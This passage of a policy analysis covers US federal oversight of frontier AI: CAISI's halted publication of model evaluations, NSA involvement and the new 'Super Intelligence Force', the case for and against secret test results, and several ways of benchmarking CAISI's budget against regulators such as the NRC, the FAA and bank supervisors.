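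The agencies helping to run the tests have also lost people. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration cut the federal cybersecurity agency's staff by a third, and that a political purge removed NSA leaders in 2025. The order includes no plan for staffing the new work at either agency. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* reports that the president, in a second document from June, asked the FBI and the intelligence director's office, among others, to maintain "deep, proactive" partnerships with the AI industry.

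### CAISI stops publishing

Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that about a week after the order, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of AI models. The officials, who included the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, wanted a pause while the government put the order into effect. CAISI would keep testing and could share its findings inside the government. This came amid growing concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing.

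The pause was still in place in November. According to ABC News, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, and OpenAI had by then urged policymakers to give the office more money and support.

The rules for the new tests are also secret. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to produce the key documents. Refusing to publish its methods would be normal for an intelligence agency but unusual for a drug regulator.

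### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October President Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the task force will coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. It answers to the president and his chief of staff.

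This is probably a smaller step towards the intelligence model than the NSA's role in testing. Clayton had been intelligence director for less than three months. Before that he was a federal prosecutor, and from 2017 to 2020 he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows much more about regulating companies than about spying. Fortune names three other members, none of whom runs an intelligence agency: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the federal personnel office.

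The work doesn't sound much like intelligence either. *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes Clayton's new job as leading broad discussions of domestic technology and economic policy. Two weeks after the announcement, *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force was concentrating on using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, which is closer to what a regulator or prosecutor does.

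*Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' to Win AI Race* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that the task force's powers were unclear when it began and that officials had 60 days to propose a legal definition. That period ended around the start of December. The task force's most concrete result so far came that month, when it set the deadline for AI companies to hire outside auditors, according to Reuters.

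### The British version

Britain has moved in the same direction more quietly. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. That September, according to Transformer, a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director. The institute also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ.

Even so, UK AISI's findings still appear in developers' published safety documents. An intelligence agency can also have a public side. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre publishes advice for companies and households, while the rest of the agency stays out of public view. Bringing intelligence officials into AI testing therefore doesn't require halting publication, as CAISI did.

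### Should test results be secret?

Publishing a detailed test report can be dangerous. If testers publish a way round a model's safeguards, anyone who wants to misuse the model can follow it. Attackers can learn which model to use even from a general finding, such as that a model is unusually good at attacking a particular kind of control system. Developers may also share more with officials who keep the information confidential, as nuclear utilities do with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

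*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) summarises a letter in which Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, supports the NSA's role but argues that CAISI should work beside it and publish as much as possible. Published results help other researchers build better tests, and they also help customers. For example, CAISI's reports on serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek let American businesses avoid those models, whereas a secret report would have protected only the officials allowed to read it.

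Outsiders can also catch mistakes in a published report. Sanders notes in CNAS's commentary that evaluators often keep their test questions secret but routinely publish their methods and results, even for tests of hacking ability. The order's classified process gives officials more freedom to choose which models to cover, so the public has to trust them more. If officials altered or played down findings to please the industry, as some critics fear, nobody outside could tell.

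The 2002 Iraq estimate shows what can go wrong when officials publish only part of a secret assessment. The classified version recorded the Energy Department's doubts about the aluminium tubes and the State Department's wider dissent. The public version left out many of the caveats and didn't say which agencies disagreed, so it sounded more certain than the analysts were. Publishing a simple verdict on each AI model while keeping the evidence and disagreements secret could mislead people in the same way.

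Software security offers a workable compromise. A researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the maker privately and publishes the details later, often after 90 days, when the maker has had time to fix it. CAISI could publish what it tested, how confident it is and whether its experts disagree, and hold back the method of attack until the developer has blocked it. This wouldn't work for every finding, because developers can't always fix a weakness in a model, and nobody should publish a working recipe for a biological weapon. But most test results are less dangerous than that, so a complete halt to publication is hard to justify unless it is brief.

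### A target for spies

Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, and his co-authors warn that an AI regulator with access to every developer's unreleased models for testing would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. Spies would have to break into only one office to reach models now spread across six companies.

In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that, according to Microsoft, came from the NSA. Within weeks attackers used one of them in WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world and disrupted British hospitals. A collection of methods for bypassing AI safeguards could do similar damage if it leaked.

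Keeping results secret only partly solves this. Secret findings are worth stealing because they are secret, and access to unreleased models is worth stealing whether or not anyone publishes the results. Storing less in one place probably helps more, for example by leaving model weights with the developers and deleting attack methods once they no longer work. The June order requires protection against insiders as well as outside hackers, but leaves the details to the framework that the government won't release.

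Nguyen and colleagues warn that too much secrecy could turn the testing body into a kind of intelligence agency without the protections that real ones have. But if the body is too little involved in security matters, it might leave dangerous abilities unexamined, and the United States could first learn of them from an adversary.

### Limits of the comparison

Intelligence agencies inform decisions that other people make. The 1947 law that created the CIA denies it police, subpoena and law enforcement powers. Even under the June order, the NSA's director can label a model but can't delay it. The Brennan Center points out that nobody knows what happens if the 30 days run out before the tests are finished, or if officials and the developer disagree about the results. The FBI is a partial exception because it gathers intelligence and investigates crimes, but it doesn't license companies or routinely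 inspect them.

A second limit is that the NSA and CIA mostly watch foreigners. American law generally treats a company incorporated in the United States as a "US person", and the government needs a court order to target its communications for intelligence purposes. Congress made this rule in 1978, after a Senate inquiry found that three American telegraph companies had secretly given the NSA copies of international telegrams for decades. So the NSA can try to learn secretly what a Chinese developer is training, but it has to ask Anthropic or OpenAI what they are training. A regulator with a legal right to the companies' records would learn more about them than a spy agency lawfully could.

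Secret agencies are also hard for the public to hold to account. After the same inquiry, Congress set up intelligence committees whose members can see classified documents but can't tell voters much of what they learn. This secrecy is tolerable when it concerns a foreign army, because publishing the information would help the enemy, but it is much harder to defend when it concerns a product that millions of Americans use at work, made by companies that lobby the same government.

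Published intelligence budgets don't help set a benchmark, because they aren't broken down by target. Congress gave the National Intelligence Program $76.5 billion for the 2024 fiscal year, but the government publishes only the total. Britain likewise publishes one combined figure for GCHQ and its two sister agencies. Nobody outside the agencies has a good way to tell what share of the American total would be right for AI. A share of 0.01 per cent would give a benchmark of about $8 million, which CAISI's budget already exceeds, while 1 per cent would give $765 million, around fifty times CAISI's budget.

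### The part it fits

Intelligence agencies are an apt comparison for the warning work in AI oversight, which includes tracking foreign developers, detecting attempts to steal model weights, and telling leaders that models may soon be able to do something dangerous. Officials need secret sources for some of this, and they have to reach a judgement before there is proof. Intelligence agencies are a poor guide to licensing, inspection and punishment, which make up much of what people want when they ask for an NRC for AI.

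The warning work also needs different staff than a licensing office does, and the government will struggle to hire them. Mahmood notes that ordinary federal salaries were capped at $195,200 in 2025, while the median software engineer in the AI industry earned more than $500,000. A few dozen excellent analysts may be more useful for this work than hundreds of inspectors, if someone with power listens to them.

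Nuclear power involves both a regulator and intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies track terrorist groups, and the NRC uses their assessments when it specifies the attacking force that a plant must be able to defeat. An AI regulator could likewise use the NSA's assessments of foreign hackers to decide how well a developer must protect its model weights.

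## How much does the measured shortfall depend on the class chosen?

The NRC's budget is about 65 times CAISI's, while the budget of the FAA's commercial space office is less than three times CAISI's. Depending on which agency is chosen, the comparison can be used to argue either that the government neglects AI or that CAISI is doing fine for its age. The sums below assume that CAISI's budget is $15 million a year. They illustrate how much the answer varies with the comparison and are not budget recommendations.

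### Dividing the budgets

The NRC requested about $892 million for fiscal year 2027 in its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). Hill Heat's *The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Proposed Fiscal Year 2027 Budget* (2026) puts this $79 million below what Congress enacted for 2026. The NRC's latest enacted budget is therefore $971.5 million, about 65 times $15 million.

Some of the NRC's budget pays for work unlike anything in AI, such as overseeing nuclear waste. According to NRC slides, reactor safety accounts for $502.3 million of the 2026 total. That is 33 times CAISI's budget. The American Nuclear Society's *Proposed FY 2027 DOE, NRC budgets ask for less* reports that the 2027 request for reactor safety is 8.3 per cent lower, partly because the NRC expects to license and inspect more efficiently. If Congress approves the request, CAISI's measured shortfall will narrow slightly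 even if nothing changes in AI oversight.

The measured shortfall varies even more between mature regulators. A White House budget document on OpenOMB, apparently for 2026, gives the FAA $13.7 billion for its operations, or 914 times CAISI's budget. Most of that is for air traffic control, and $1.84 billion, or 123 times CAISI's budget, is for aviation safety.

For a young regulator the sum is short. The same OpenOMB document gives the FAA's commercial space office $41.8 million, which is 2.8 times CAISI's budget. (The FAA's own budget estimates put the office slightly lower, at $39.6 million.)

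The Federal Reserve's figure for bank supervision is a number of people, so it must first be converted to dollars. Three developers with 15 supervisors each would need 45 people, and six developers with 20 each would need 120. At $350,000 a person, that would cost between $15.8 million and $42 million, or 1.1 to 2.8 times CAISI's budget. The cost per person comes from IFP, which multiplies a top federal salary of $195,200 by 1.8 to cover benefits and other running costs. It seems about right, since the NRC's 2026 budget works out at $348,000 for each of its 2,792 planned staff.

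CAISI already spends its money on other work, mainly testing. If it kept doing that work and added supervisors, it would need between $31 million and $57 million, or 2.1 to 3.8 times what it has.

The same calculation can't be done for intelligence agencies, because the government publishes only their total budget, $76.5 billion. CAISI's budget is about 0.02 per cent of that, and nobody outside the agencies can tell whether AI should get a larger or smaller share.

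| Comparison | Calculation | Times CAISI's budget |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, whole budget | $971.5m ÷ $15m | 65 |
| NRC, reactor safety only | $502.3m ÷ $15m | 33 |
| FAA commercial space office | $41.8m ÷ $15m | 2.8 |
| Bank supervision, low | 3 × 15 × $350,000 = $15.8m; ÷ $15m | 1.1 |
| Bank supervision, high | 6 × 20 × $350,000 = $42m; ÷ $15m | 2.8 |
| Intelligence agencies | unknown share of $76.5bn | none |

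### The NRC's budget per site

The bank calculation multiplies a team by the number of firms, but the NRC calculation doesn't adjust for the number of plants the NRC oversees. Adjusting for it changes the result a great deal. The NRC's whole budget comes to about $17.7 million for each of its roughly 55 sites. At that rate, overseeing six developers would cost $106 million, or 7 times CAISI's budget. Counting only the reactor safety money, it would cost $55 million, or 3.7 times CAISI's budget.

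Most of the factor of 65 arises because there are far more reactor sites than frontier developers. Per site, the mature regulator's figure isn't far from those of the other comparisons.

This calculation probably makes the benchmark too low. An agency has to write rules and do research whether it oversees 55 sites or six, so one with a ninth of the sites would need more than a ninth of the money. A frontier developer may also take more work to regulate than a reactor site, since it changes faster and officials understand its product less well.

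The per-site figure also shows a weakness in the bank calculation. The NRC stations only two inspectors at a site, but it has about 51 staff per site counting headquarters. The Federal Reserve's 15 to 20 people are likewise only the dedicated team, without the lawyers, economists and managers who support it. The $42 million is therefore better read as the cost of dedicated teams than of a whole supervisory agency.

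### Costing the tasks

Another approach is to list what the government has asked CAISI to do, estimate the people and computing power each task requires, and add up the cost.

IFP did this in 2026. It took the tasks from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and from the Commerce Secretary's announcement about the office, then sorted them into four groups:

- bringing AI experts into government, at $3.5 million a year
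- developing tests and standards, at $24.6 million
- monitoring the field and running the tests, at $13.7 million
- sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry, at $10.2 million

These add up to $52 million. Managers, support staff, overheads, outside contracts and computing bring the total to $84 million for what IFP calls an equipped CAISI, or 5.6 times the present budget. A limited CAISI would cost $26 million, or 1.7 times the present budget. It could run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it would have little capacity to work with industry or to advise intelligence agencies on what to look for.

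The White House's request of $27 million for 2027 would pay for roughly the limited version. IFP notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which greatly increased what models could do in cyberattacks. Congress still hadn't settled the 2027 budget in November, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, and the stopgap funding expires on 11 December.

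IFP assumes that tests will run for many years before they need major updates, so engineers can move on to other work. That looks optimistic, since Hassabis proposed replacing outdated tests perhaps every quarter. If he is closer to the truth, the $24.6 million for developing tests is a permanent cost and may be too low.

Two other cost estimates are of the same order. One, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, Center for a New American Security, November 2025), proposes 100 staff at about $342,000 each, $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million for computing. The total is $59.2 million, or 3.9 times CAISI's budget.

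The Federation of American Scientists' more ambitious plan, *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, would turn CAISI into a centre with 80 to 150 technical staff that tests models, does its own safety research and warns the president directly in an emergency. The centre would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, or 4.5 to 10 times CAISI's budget, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up.

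The setup would include a computing facility secure enough to protect model weights from foreign governments' spies. According to the memo, the centre couldn't safely host models for its most thorough tests without one. The government might avoid much of this expense if officials studied the weights on the developers' premises, but it would then depend on the developers' security.

The agreement between the three costings is weaker evidence than it looks, because Egan and colleagues and IFP both start from roughly the top of the ordinary federal pay scale and add about 80 per cent, and all three costings come from Washington organisations that want CAISI to grow. IFP also checked its staffing estimate against UK AISI and similar bodies, so even costing uses a reference class, though only to judge how many people a task takes.

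### Matching Britain's effort

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year on its AI testing centre if it matched the share of government spending that Britain devotes to UK AISI. That is 57 times CAISI's budget, almost as large as the multiple from the NRC comparison. But UK AISI's actual budget is only five or six times CAISI's. The rest of the multiple comes from scaling that budget up to the size of US government spending.

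The $850 million looks too high even on those terms. American federal spending is about $7 trillion a year and British public spending is about £1.3 trillion, or $1.7 trillion, so the scaling factor should be about four. Four times UK AISI's budget of $80 million to $90 million is $320 million to $360 million. IFP may have used a larger figure for that budget or a narrower measure of British spending.

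Matching shares is a fair way to compare how highly two governments prioritize AI testing, but a poor way to estimate need, because testing whether a model can help with biological weapons takes the same work in a large country as in a small one. IFP uses the $850 million figure to show that $84 million would be modest, not as a spending proposal.

### Are they the right tasks?

Task costing takes the assigned tasks as given. In the staffing plan from Egan and colleagues, ten of the 100 employees look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models, the same number study biological dangers, and no post is specifically for loss of control. This allocation reflects the administration's priorities. Someone who thinks loss of control is the main danger could accept every figure in the plan and still think the office is badly underfunded.

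None of the three costings includes a licensing system either. Applying the same method to steamboat inspectors in 1840 would have shown them to be fully funded at $5 an inspection, because the law required so little of them.

Congress has run into this problem too. In June 2026 the House science committee considered a bill to authorise $20 million a year for CAISI. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment, saying it was not yet possible to know exactly how much CAISI needed, Roll Call reports. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts, for much the same reason.

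### Nine auditing regimes

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, tried to choose comparison industries by their features. They began with sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure, kept those with especially fast innovation, judged by patents, and chose a typical product or security system in each. This gave them nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover airliners, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, on the power grid and at defence contractors. The ninth is European and covers large online platforms.

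Stein and colleagues scored each regime low, medium or high on seven factors, using public data as stand-ins. To measure uncertainty about the risks, for example, they looked at the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft. Public bodies did more of the auditing where a few firms dominated the market and where the audits were critical. They call an audit critical if the risks are uncertain, outsiders could be badly hurt, a firm's claims are expensive to check, and the information is sensitive. Where public bodies did more of the auditing, they also employed more auditors.

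To estimate the staff needed for AI, Stein and colleagues divided the number of public auditors in each industry by its revenue, then multiplied by $25 billion, their figure for the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024. The FAA had about 1,822 relevant staff for aviation's $63 billion in revenue, or 29 per billion dollars, which gives about 720 staff for AI. The last two columns below add the cost at $350,000 a person.

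| Regime | Public audit staff | Scaled to AI | Cost a year | Times CAISI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 40 | 1,250–2,000 | $438m–$700m | 29–47 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 | $210m–$315m | 14–21 |
| Power grid cybersecurity | under 30 | 250–400 | $88m–$140m | 6–9 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 | $35m–$70m | 2–5 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices, accounts | 30 or fewer each | under 30 | under $10.5m | under 0.7 |

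Stein and colleagues conclude that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public auditors if AI's risks, uncertainty and market concentration stay high. They propose that officials run the most sensitive tests and that private auditors, under public oversight, do most checks of company procedures.

On their three-point scale, AI's average score could be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86. Company accounts score 1.43 and nuclear cybersecurity 2.66, so AI could belong near either end of the table. The factors make the choice of class more explicit, but that choice still depends largely on the disputed size of the hazard.

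Scaling by revenue is also crude, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. Their estimate for nuclear cybersecurity scales 40 people up to as many as 2,000 because they divide by sales of security products for nuclear plants, a market worth well under $1 billion, rather than by the plants' own revenue. The method implies that if AI companies doubled their prices and kept their customers, the government would need twice as many auditors. The study also describes existing regimes without measuring whether they work, so it assumes, like the benchmark argument, that older industries get about the right amount of oversight.

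Bank supervision isn't among the nine cases, and the credit-rating case concerns a small office at the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the table doesn't show that financial oversight in general needs few people.

Stein and colleagues checked their result by asking 11 specialists from AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits how much work it would take to audit one advanced model. Their estimates ranged from 10 to 100 person-months for each of four demanding kinds of test, or 40 to 400 person-months per model. If six developers each released four models a year, the tests would require 80 to 800 full-time staff and cost $28 million to $280 million, which is 1.9 to 19 times CAISI's budget. This method avoids the problem with revenue, but the specialists' estimates differ by a factor of ten.

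### Which conclusions survive

CAISI's funding falls short under all three kinds of regulator and every task costing, though only just in the lowest-cost bank case. It is enough only if AI resembles company accounts or radio devices, or if the benchmark is a very small share of intelligence spending. Comparing AI to company accounts or radio devices would be reasonable for someone who thinks its dangers are limited and well understood.

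The size of the shortfall varies much more. The space office, bank supervision and the three task costings all put the right budget for CAISI between 1 and 10 times the present one. Estimates of 30 times or more come from using a mature regulator's total budget, scaling up nuclear cybersecurity by revenue, or accepting IFP's $850 million. So one can argue that CAISI needs several times its budget without treating AI like nuclear power, but the case for dozens of times mostly depends on that comparison. Even with nuclear power as the model, one has to compare whole agencies to reach dozens, because the NRC's spending per site gives only 4 to 7 times.

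The sums are small under most of the methods. Raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to IFP's $84 million would cost $69 million a year, about 0.001 per cent of federal spending. Even a budget the size of the NRC's would be only about 0.014 per cent. A legislator who is unsure whether the right factor is 3 or 10 could therefore choose 10 without risking much public money, provided the office could hire enough good people.

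None of these figures measures legal power. CAISI couldn't make a developer hand over a model even with 65 times its budget. The NRC, the space office and bank supervisors can all compel the companies they oversee to provide information, so CAISI falls short of each of them in legal power, however the figures compare.

### Changing one assumption

If there were twice as many frontier developers, the bank-based figure would double, to between $31.5 million and $84 million. IFP's cost estimate would rise by less, because a test for one developer's models also works on another's. If only the monitoring and its share of the overheads doubled, an equipped CAISI would cost about $106 million instead of $84 million. The comparison with the NRC's total budget wouldn't change, which is a good reason to distrust it as a measure of workload.

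The table shows how this and two changes to CAISI's own budget affect four of the results. The NRC per-site and bank columns start from six developers, and the bank column uses teams of 20.

| Assumption | NRC, total | NRC, per site | Bank supervision | IFP, equipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 65 | 7 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| Twice as many developers | 65 | 14 | 5.6 | 7 |
| CAISI has $10m | 97 | 11 | 4.2 | 8.4 |
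| CAISI has $27m | 36 | 4 | 1.6 | 3.1 |

There is a case for using $10 million, the figure ABC News gives, because the other $5 million is borrowed. Egan and colleagues note that agencies must usually repay such loans in full over five years. CAISI's parent institute had repaid 20 per cent of this one by November 2025. Leaving out the borrowed money raises every factor by half.

Pay could affect the shortfall as much as the number of developers does. The figure of $350,000 per person is right only if good people will accept a federal salary of about $195,000, but the median software engineer in the AI industry earned more than $500,000 in 2025. If CAISI had to pay $500,000 and its other costs per person stayed the same, each employee would cost about $655,000. The larger bank-style team of 120 people would then cost $79 million (5.2 times CAISI's budget) instead of $42 million, and CAISI's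 current budget of $15 million would cover 23 people instead of 43.
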